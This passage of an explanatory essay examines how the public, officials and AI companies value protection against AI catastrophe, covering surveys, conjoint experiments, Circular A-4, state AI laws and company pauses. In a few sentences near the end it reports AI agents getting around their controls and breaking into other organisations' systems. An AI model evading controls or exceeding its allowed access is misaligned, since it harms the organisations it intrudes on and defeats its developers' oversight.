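which happens after round 56. Players did take more risks towards the end, although nearly half were already choosing the risky gamble in round 50. Those who could lose everything were much more careful. Only about 10% of them took the risk in round 50, and their choices stayed close to the best strategy throughout. So people can take account of what extinction would cost them when they have practised and the prize is a few pounds. Since the chance of extinction was always 5%, the experiment can't show whether they would have behaved differently at 0.5%.

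### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

A payment to prevent extinction should depend on how bad extinction would be as well as on its probability. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed comparing three outcomes, which *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted as no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the step from the second outcome to the third was worse than the step from the first to the second, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

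Schubert and colleagues asked the question of samples of the British and American public and of Oxford students, in research with 2,507 participants in total. They counted participants who thought the second step was worse as judging extinction uniquely bad. Some groups read a changed version of the question. The percentages below cover only people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

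| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Of the students reading the original version, 37% judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with 86% of 28 people who considered reducing such dangers the most important cause. The result for sterility in the American sample could be due to chance, but the other changes clearly raised the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future that extinction would prevent.

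The majority's answer isn't scope insensitivity, because four times as many people die in the first step as in the second, and anyone who judges a catastrophe by its death toll should find the first step worse. By that standard, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter more than preventing a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Someone who also counts future generations could value preventing extinction many times more than that. In Jones's model, adding one future generation nearly doubled the best level of spending.

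A reminder about the long term more than doubled the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, so without the reminder, many people probably didn't consider the future before answering. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to take this view. Neither result shows that the majority is mistaken, since a thoughtful person can believe that people who will never exist lose nothing.

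The question was only which step was worse, so the answers can't show how much more anyone would pay to prevent extinction. In a separate American sample of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues asked how important it was to fund work against extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally important. The researchers didn't tell participants how likely extinction was, how far the work would reduce the danger, or what it would cost them.

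## What the public says it would give up for AI safety

Most surveys about AI safety also leave out the probability, the effect and the cost, and Americans then approve of almost any safeguard. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful AI systems, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky one.

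These percentages don't measure WTP, because someone who would pay $1 and someone who would pay $1,000 each count as one supporter. Let S(t) be the share of people who would still support a measure if it cost each of them *t* dollars. Average WTP is the area under that curve:

average WTP = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 upwards.

A poll that mentions no cost measures support only at zero cost. If support falls in a straight line from 81% at no cost to zero at $10, average willingness to pay is about $4, but if it reaches zero only at $1,000, the average is about $400.

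### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Researchers can learn more from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once and researchers estimate how much each feature affects those choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

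Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would set the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

People picked about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The three effects are roughly additive, so people as a group would still lean towards a safety proposal that firms wrote for one country over an innovation proposal that governments wrote for the whole world.

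The 12 points understate the preference somewhat. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice couldn't show which aim people preferred. When the aims differed, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time. People chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, which suggests that many had no strong view, but the order was random, so this doesn't bias the result. About 39% of people failed a demanding attention check, and leaving them out made the preference for safety only slightly stronger.

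The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in India and China, where it fell just short of statistical significance once Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the answers to match the population. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else.

Such results can be turned into a price only if the proposals also differ in cost. Suppose each proposal came with a yearly tax, and an extra $100 of tax made people 6 points less likely to choose it. The safety aim's 12 points would then be worth $200 a year. Lundgren and Tallberg included no cost, so their 12 points can't be converted to dollars. They also didn't specify how much safer anyone would be, and the harms they described to respondents were mostly things like job losses and surveillance, not extinction.

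An earlier conjoint experiment by Ehret came somewhat closer to measuring a price by varying the economic effects of AI systems. According to the summary in The Living Library, both these effects and ethical concerns strongly influenced what people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China wanted governments to do about AI. Countries varied considerably in how much weight people gave to ethics relative to the economy when deciding whether to prohibit a system.

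One of Lundgren and Tallberg's results bears on the premium view. As they predicted, people who found AI's consequences unpredictable favoured safety more strongly than people who found them predictable. Ambiguity aversion could explain this, but so could a belief that AI is more dangerous, since people who considered AI risky also favoured safety more strongly. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations because they compared people who already held different views instead of varying how predictable AI seemed.

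*Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that people who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to support further development of AI. The question didn't distinguish risks with known probabilities from risks with unknown ones, so this correlation can't show what people think of ambiguity either.

### Polls that name something to give up

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and faster or less regulated development. Gallup asked American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure, leaving about 80% who chose the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules respondents had in mind or how much delay they would accept. When YouGov asked a similar question in seven EU countries,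 55% to 73% put effective regulation first. Euronews (2025) reports that 11% to 20% preferred free development with less regulation.

American politicians who oppose strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead in AI. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Swartz works for the firm, and his article advertises its data service. The article doesn't give the exact wording of the question or the size of the majority.

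In this question, the rules would only "potentially" give China the lead, so a voter who thought this very unlikely could choose the rules without expecting to give up anything. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, but a majority also wanted the US to keep its lead and slow China's progress.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute calls its research independent, but it writes for policymakers who are deciding on AI safety rules, and the report's title is itself a political argument. The main question asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. The standards would require companies to prevent people from using their most advanced models to make biological weapons, and to prevent the models from evading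 human control. Without regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Voters chose the standards by 78% to 8%, but as the report describes the options, the description of the standards mentioned two frightening dangers and no expense.

Results also depended on the alternative. The institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when it was mandatory standards. These results can be consistent, because a ban is worth less if less danger would remain without it, and voters may expect standards to remove much of the danger. A single figure for "support for a ban" therefore can't measure the ban's value.

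Voters were also more cautious when they didn't have to choose. When the institute asked them to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

### Who bears the cost

The nonprofit Fathom made the most systematic attempt to ask the public about trade-offs. It surveyed 2,036 Americans online in early 2026 (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026). People rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, rated them again with a drawback attached, and then chose between conflicting principles.

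Mentioning a drawback made little difference to support for the most popular principles. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 87% still considered it important to hold companies accountable for harm "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and that 86% still supported verifying that AI is safe even if this slowed innovation. But liability is a cost to companies, and respondents may not have expected to pay any of it themselves. Some of the other drawbacks included higher costs for taxpayers, but the published accounts don't give an amount.

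Support was weaker when the United States would have to give up some control over AI. Without any trade-off, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks, or AGI) until the risks are better understood. But when the alternative was for the United States to keep full control over its own AI, only 49% chose international coordination on AGI. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the country to give up control.

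This doesn't necessarily conflict with Swartz's results, because some voters may mind letting other countries influence American decisions much more than losing a lead. The table compares the choices for which the pollsters give percentages.

| Poll | Safety option | Alternative | Chose safety | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety and data security rules | Develop AI as quickly as possible | About 80% | 9% |
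| YouGov, seven EU countries | Effective regulation | Freer development | 55–73% | 11–20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Fathom | International coordination on AGI | Full US control over its AI | 49% | 41% |

Fathom also has an interest in the subject. It says that its mission is to build a system for governing AI, that philanthropists fund it, and that it takes no money from corporations. Fathom's *New Poll* publicised the results while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification of AI products, an idea that did well in the survey. Fathom's interest is a reason to check the wording of its questions, though its finding that support falls when America would lose control does not help the case for more governance, which Fathom wants.

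### How the danger is described

People might give up more if someone described the danger differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

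Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and most demographic groups ranked them worst or second worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger that no one has experienced, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. People may also have dismissed the messages about extinction because they thought extinction unlikely.

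Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, inequality or mental health, so the experiment doesn't show that catastrophe in general is a poor subject for a campaign. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average a lot. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

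Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, so it made sense for them to test which messages prompt action. Their scores are relative, however, and don't measure how much people value preventing each harm. Someone might sign a petition about jobs more readily than one about extinction and still pay more to prevent extinction than to protect jobs.

Arguments about extinction did affect the audience at the Harvard event, whose median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares also asked people to rate their confidence in their estimates on a five-point scale. The average rating rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. On the premium view, a higher best guess raises the value of protection, but greater confidence in that guess should reduce the extra amount that people would pay because of ambiguity.

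The survey can't show which effect was larger. Its only question about priorities was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share of the audience who strongly agreed rose from 73% before the event to 85% after it, but most people had already given the strongest possible answer beforehand. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was the speaker and had co-written the survey.

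Other groups were less convinced than this self-selected audience. Kestin and Soares cite polls with the same wording in which 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

### The missing price

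The published estimates of what protection against AI catastrophe is worth come from calculations rather than surveys. Jones, for example, multiplies a 1% risk of death by the usual value of a life to get $100,000 a person for avoiding that risk. Growiec and Prettner derive their figures from assumptions about growth and how much people value consumption. A survey could find that people would pay far less, or that they refuse to answer.

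Searches found no survey that asks the public how much money they would pay for a lower chance of AI catastrophe. They also found no experiment that compares what people would give up when told the probability of catastrophe with what others would give up when told it is unknown. Without such an experiment, a government that adds an ambiguity premium to its AI safety budget on its citizens' behalf has to rely on experiments about urns, insurance and theft.

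## How officials and AI companies act without a probability

Officials' own attitudes to unknown probabilities may influence the rules they write, whatever the public would pay for protection. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, measured these attitudes by interviewing 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiating for their governments, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities.

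### What negotiators did with Ellsberg's urn

Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns. Each time, they picked a colour to bet on and an urn to draw from, or said they had no preference between the urns. One of the three was Ellsberg's urn, with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. In another, a coin toss decided whether all 100 balls were red or all were black. The third came with the opinions of two experts with excellent records. One expert was certain that every ball was red, and the other was certain that every ball was black.

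| Urn compared with the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | No preference | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Two contradictory experts | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |

The coin urn tested whether ambiguity aversion comes only from miscalculating the odds. A bet on it wins exactly half the time, so anyone who works out the odds should value it the same as the 50–50 urn. If people avoid Ellsberg's urn only because two-stage problems confuse them, those who handle the coin urn correctly shouldn't avoid Ellsberg's. But 22 of the 41 people who handled the coin urn correctly, or 54%, still preferred known odds to Ellsberg's urn. The share was not much higher among the other 39, at 62%. Berger and Bosetti conclude that the aversion doesn't necessarily come from error and may be a genuine preference.

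This conclusion is weakest for the negotiators, who matter most. Only 15 of the 43 negotiators handled the coin urn correctly, compared with 26 of the 37 others, and eight of those 15 had no preference about Ellsberg's urn either. So at most seven negotiators combined correct arithmetic with a dislike of unknown odds. Some of the rest may have been confused or not tried very hard. A winning bet paid €50, but only one respondent in 50 played for real money, so a bet with even odds was worth 50 cents on average.

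A second experiment, with 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan, supports the general conclusion more firmly. Of these students, 70% preferred known odds to Ellsberg's urn, and the share was almost the same among those who had handled the coin urn correctly. The people at the conference were therefore somewhat less averse to ambiguity than the students economists usually study.

But the preference can be unreasonable even if the arithmetic is correct. Everyone was free to pick a colour, so they could have turned Ellsberg's urn into an even bet by tossing a coin to choose, as Raiffa suggested. The bets also offered only gains, and the earlier experiments found much less aversion when people stood to lose. Nobody had to pay for known odds, so a negotiator who would have given up a cent for them counts the same as one who would have given up €10. A government therefore can't use the results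 to work out how large a premium to add.

Berger and Bosetti suggest that governments which ignore ambiguity aversion will undervalue strict climate policies. This requires a further inference, because the negotiators were choosing for themselves. An official may dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents when €50 of her own is at stake, and still think she should ignore that dislike when spending public money.

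### Circular A-4

US agencies estimate a proposed rule's costs and benefits in dollars using Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued in 2003. When an agency can't put a number on an important benefit, the circular recommends a break-even analysis, like the one that gave 1 in 340,000 for the company's six months of tests. It also allows an agency that lacks data to consider deferring the decision.

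The requirement is stricter for rules whose annual effects reach $1 billion. For these, the agency should present a formal analysis of the uncertainty, with probabilities for the possible results. An order to delay the company's model would cost $5 billion, so officials would need a probability distribution for a danger whose probability nobody can estimate. They could take one from the expert surveys, but a critic could then ask why they had chosen those experts.

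The budget office issued a longer version in November 2023, after a public consultation. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) lists the changes. Agencies were to display important unquantified effects prominently, so that readers wouldn't mistake the dollar total for the whole answer. The new version also encouraged agencies to run pilot projects and to design rules that would produce data when benefits and costs were uncertain.

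Another change removed the presumption that society is neutral towards risk. Under that presumption, an agency treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as being as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Without it, the agency can count the gamble as worse, because people who had just lost $1 trillion would miss each further dollar more. This is a reason to pay extra for protection even when the probability is known, so it differs from an ambiguity premium.

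The 2023 version also let agencies count some effects on foreigners in their main analysis, whereas the 2003 version has them report effects abroad separately. This difference matters a great deal for a danger to everyone on Earth. If officials valued every life at $10 million, wherever the person lived, the tests would break even at about 1 in 8 million.

The choice of discount rate matters as much as many disputes about probability. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the draft of the 2023 version proposed 1.7%. Preventing $1 trillion of harm 50 years from now is worth $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $430 billion at 1.7%. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) recalls telling the budget office, as one of its eight reviewers, that 1.7% was falsely precise and that something like 3% would be easier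 to defend.

The new version applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, but President Trump signed an order withdrawing it on 31 January 2025. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* quotes Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calling the withdrawal "the right thing to do". The 2003 version is in force again, and Cordes considers it still useful, though he would have liked a broader one.

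The courts are unlikely to settle these questions. Sidley's *President Trump's Executive Order Seeks to Reduce Federal Regulation* (2025), a law firm's client note, points out that judges seldom look closely at technical choices such as a discount rate. The value a federal agency places on protection can therefore change with the president, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

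The same order directed agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one. An agency that wanted to require safety tests would have to eliminate ten existing rules, whether it thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% or one in a million.

### The case for quantifying anyway

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed adding catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4. He wanted agencies to put numbers on such risks, however uncertain, rather than fall back on a precautionary principle. Agencies weren't doing so at the time, and he knew of no public cost-benefit assessment by a regulator that had tried to value protection against misaligned AI.

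Phillips-Robins's case rests partly on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an official would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. She can avoid this loss by making her probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 1. Critics object that she could refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins replies that officials, like the company's directors, can't avoid deciding, so leaving a danger alone is itself a bet.

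I don't think the reply fully proves his point. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might pay only 40 cents for either ticket. If both cost 50 cents, she buys neither, and nobody can take money from her. Likewise, an official who has to choose between regulating and not regulating never has to buy both tickets. The argument works against some inconsistent officials, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes a decision has a single probability in mind.

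He is more convincing when he points out that officials can't use precaution alone to decide which measures against a pandemic to fund, or how much to spend on them, since none of them rules out the worst case. He also argues that cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in Washington that trying to replace it would waste effort.

Phillips-Robins also acknowledges that the numbers can be unreliable, partly because of fat tails, meaning that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve implies. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the American S&P 500 share index was 50.3%. Had monthly changes followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest would have been about 16%. The economist Martin Weitzman proved that if a catastrophe's tail is fat enough, standard assumptions about risk aversion imply that the expected loss is infinite and that society should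 give up nearly everything to prevent it. An agency can avoid this absurd conclusion by capping the loss at the value it places on human survival, but its answer then depends heavily on the cap.

Another problem is that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else an agency might do. He answers that officials should trust an estimate less the more extravagant it is. A simple version of this assumes that the benefits of government programmes follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of σ lives. If someone claims that a new programme will save X lives, and the claim has a typical error of τ, the best estimate of its benefit is

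X × σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

If σ is 1,000 lives and the error is as large as the claim, a claim of 1,000 lives is worth 500, a claim of 10,000 is worth 99, and a claim of a million is worth one.

This rules out extravagant claims, but perhaps some sound ones too. That bell curve gives almost no probability to a programme saving a million lives, so an official who relied on it would dismiss a sound proposal to prevent a pandemic. His own warning about fat tails is a good reason not to assume a bell curve for catastrophes.

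He asks agencies to give a persuasive explanation in words alongside the numbers, and he thinks this explanation is always necessary, so an agency could not act on the numbers alone. When probability estimates are as poor as they are for AI, the decision would probably depend mostly on the explanation. That brings his position closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons that citizens can examine.

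### Laws that leave the likelihood vague

Legislators writing rules for advanced AI have set precise thresholds for how severe a harm must be or how powerful a model must be, but only vague ones for how likely the harm must be. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

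The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of harming at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that moved it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union bases its approach on what AI models can do. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, define risk tiers by their models' capabilities and decide in advance how they will respond at each tier.

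| Rule | Severity | Capability or computing | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 people or $1 billion | Mainly 10²⁶ operations | "Unreasonable risk" |
| EU code of practice | Company estimates it | Tiers based on capabilities | Company estimates it, in words if it prefers |

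The code comes closest to requiring a probability, because companies that sign it must estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. But they can answer with a word like "moderate", which two companies may use for risks that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Words such as "material" let companies judge which risks count. At $10 million a life, a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 50 people is an expected loss of $5 million, while a 1 in a million chance of killing every American is an expected loss of $3.4 billion. A company's lawyers might well decide that the first risk is material and the second is too remote to mention. In return for this vagueness, regulators get a rule they can enforce, because they can check how much computing a company used without having to agree with it about the chance of extinction.

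SB 53 can rely on the word "material" instead of a probability because its main duties place little burden on developers. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which would be worth doing even if the danger were very small. A law that ordered a long delay would be much harder to defend on that basis.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Reporting and disclosure requirements ease the dilemma a little by producing some of the missing evidence.

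### What the companies' pauses cost, and why

AI companies also tie their precautions to capability. OpenAI's safety framework requires the strictest safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in some field. In August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cyberattacks. It stopped internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter controls.

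A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is describing its evidence without giving a probability. After testing a model for a few weeks, it is in much the same position as the doctor whose drug killed nobody in a trial of 300 patients. Using the phrase puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, much as Price recommends. How heavy that burden is depends on how much evidence of safety the company requires before it considers a danger ruled out.

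OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It still went ahead with the model. In September it classified Astra as Critical and began to release it with restrictions on its use for cyberattacks. Later that month, after another agent had got around its controls, OpenAI paused more of its training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of a successor.

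In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But in August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

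These decisions don't by themselves show how much a company values other people's safety, because a pause also lowers its own risk of lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. If six months of delay cost the company in our example $5 billion, two weeks cost about $385 million, and a company that accepts the two-week delay must think it worth at least that much. If avoiding the lawsuits and other losses is worth $300 million to the company, the pause shows only that it values other people's safety at $85 million or more. If avoiding them is worth $400 million, the company would pause even if it cared nothing for other people. Outsiders don't know these amounts, and the companies may not know them either.

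Competition changes how much a pause costs a company without changing how much the company values safety. Suppose a company values the protection from a pause at $1 billion, counting all its reasons. It might pause if it has a comfortable lead and would lose $400 million in sales, but carry on if a rival is close behind and it would lose $3 billion. Anthropic's new policy fits this pattern, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic cares less about safety now. It does show that Anthropic no longer treats safeguards as worth any cost, which is what its old pledge implied if taken literally.

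A company can also spend far too little on protection because its own losses are limited. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, even if it causes the $3,400 trillion of harm in the earlier calculation. If it cared only about its shareholders, it would count about 0.03% of the damage.

We also can't infer from a pause what probability the managers had in mind. Paying $385 million to halve the danger makes sense whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten, with or without a premium for ignorance. And both companies had just seen their agents break into other organisations' systems, so they would have had reason to stop and repair that fault even if they thought extinction impossible.

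## Whether the experimental results carry over to AI catastrophe

Without a survey that asks what the public would pay for AI safety, a government that wants a figure has to use one estimated for another danger. Economists call this benefit transfer. Jones did this when he took the value of a life that US agencies use for ordinary safety rules and applied it to extinction. An official would also be doing it if they added an ambiguity premium from an insurance experiment to an AI safety budget.

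### How benefit transfer works and how far it misses

Agencies transfer values because a new survey for every policy would take too much time and money. The simplest method is to copy the value unchanged. OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, part of a 2025 guide for governments, advises against this when incomes differ, and gives a correction:

new VSL = old VSL × (new income ÷ old income)^e.

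The exponent *e* describes how fast VSL rises with income. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* sets it at 1, so the recommended American value of $8.5 million becomes $4.25 million in a country half as rich. A more elaborate method transfers a whole equation that predicts WTP from the size of the risk, people's incomes and other features of the new setting.

To test a transfer, researchers pick a place where someone has measured the value directly, predict it from studies done elsewhere, and compare the two. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, gathered 1,071 such comparisons from 31 studies. The median error was 39%, so half of the predictions were off by more than $39 for every $100 of measured value. Predictions from equations were more accurate than values copied from other places, and combining several studies tended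 to help. Copied values were more accurate when the places were similar.

Other tests give less support for corrections. *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) reports an average error of 38% when researchers used one country's value for avoiding episodes of ill health to estimate another's, and correcting for income and health didn't reduce the error. *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?* finds that equations fitted to many countries' studies did no better on average than simple transfers. Some errors are much larger, including one of more than 7,000% in a table in *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark*.

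Most of these researchers applied a value measured for one good to a similar good, such as cleaner water in two different places. AI catastrophe differs from car crashes or house fires far more than those goods differ from each other. The error in applying values from such risks to AI catastrophe can't be calculated, because nobody has directly measured the value of protection against it. Even the ordinary error of 39% is larger than the 25% to 30% that insurers added to their average premiums under ambiguity.

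### From a small danger to a large one

At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000, removing a 1% chance is worth $100,000, and removing a 10% chance is worth $1 million. Many people could pay $1,000. But $1 million is about 12 times American GDP per person, and if every American paid it over ten years, the annual total would exceed the country's GDP.

VSL describes small cuts in danger, so multiplying it by a large one goes beyond what it measures. A simple model shows where the proportion breaks. Suppose a person has *w* dollars to spend and gets no satisfaction from money after her death. The most she would pay to remove a chance *r* of dying is the *v* that satisfies

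u(w − v) = (1 − r) × u(w).

If her VSL is proportional to her wealth, as the OECD's exponent of 1 implies, this becomes

v = w × [1 − (1 − r)^(VSL/w)].

The table compares simple multiplication with this formula, first for someone who can spend only one year's income of $85,000, then for someone who can draw on 40 years of it, or $3.4 million. Both have a VSL of $10 million.

| Chance of death removed | Simple multiplication | One year's income | Forty years' income |
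|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $994 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $58,900 | $99,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $85,000, less 35 cents | $906,000 |

The choice of column hardly matters for the smallest danger, but for a 1% danger it matters a great deal whether people can spend future income. Jones points out that income is an annual amount while WTP reflects the value of decades of remaining life, so paying more than a year's income isn't absurd. But although one person can borrow from another, humanity as a whole can't borrow from anyone, so the labour and computers for this year's safety work have to come out of this year's production. The formula also implies that people would live on 35 cents to escape a 10% danger, which nobody would really do, so it isn't believable for dangers that large.

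Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, raised the same problem for the pandemic. If each life is valued at $10 million, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion, and he gave the size of the risk reductions as one reason to think that figure is too high. OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* cites the economist Jonathan Colmer, who argues that large risks should instead raise the value, because people demand more to accept a danger than they would pay to escape it. In the model, the person with 40 years' income would pay $906,000 to escape a 10% danger but want $1.24 million to accept one. The larger figure seems fairer to me if a company imposes the danger on people who never agreed to it.

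For payments, though, WTP clearly rises less than proportionally with the size of the risk cut, because budgets are limited. The OECD also finds that the VSL implied by survey answers falls steeply as the cut grows. Scope insensitivity may explain some of that fall. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the cuts offered in surveys may be too small to mean anything to respondents. If so, people might give more considered answers about a 1% danger than about a 1 in 10,000 danger, and values from larger cuts would be better to transfer.

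Another way to respect the budget is to express deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) does this for major pandemics and finds that society would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid them. But part of that figure comes from the risk of an economic slump, so it can't be used to value lives alone in the case of AI.

### Likely and unlikely catastrophes

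The fourfold pattern predicts that people avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely. The premium people would pay for protection because the probability of AI catastrophe is unknown therefore depends on their estimate of it. Someone who estimates 1%, but treats an unknown 1% like a known 3%, would pay three times as much as if the 1% were known. Someone who estimates 80%, but treats an unknown 80% like a known 76%, would pay 5% less. The most alarmed people might therefore pay the most for protection, but less than they would if the probability were known.

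A single electorate probably contains both kinds of people, because Americans' estimates of the danger differ widely. But the evidence for a shift in either direction is weak, and it mostly concerns chances of about 10% or more, so it provides little information about people who put the danger at 1 in 1,000.

### Who pays and who dies

A person who insures her house gets the whole benefit of her payment. If she gives $100 to AI safety, she reduces everyone's risk very slightly, including her own, but $100 from each of 340 million Americans would raise $34 billion. Voluntary payments should therefore fall below what the protection is worth to people. A tax avoids this problem because everyone who votes for the programme must also help fund it, and people may be willing to pay extra for the safety of others. The OECD lists whether protection is private or public among the factors that may change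 VSL, but finds the evidence on such factors too mixed to justify an adjustment.

A catastrophe also kills people's heirs. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show why that might affect how much people value protection. A purely selfish person sees no difference between her own death and everyone's. If she cares about her descendants, their survival partly makes up for her death, but nothing makes up for extinction.

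Suppose a person who cares only about her own life has a 2% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and a programme permanently cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. If each year of life is equally good, her expected future becomes about 5% more valuable. If she instead cares equally about every later generation, and births exactly replace deaths, her family's expected future doubles from 500 years to 1,000.

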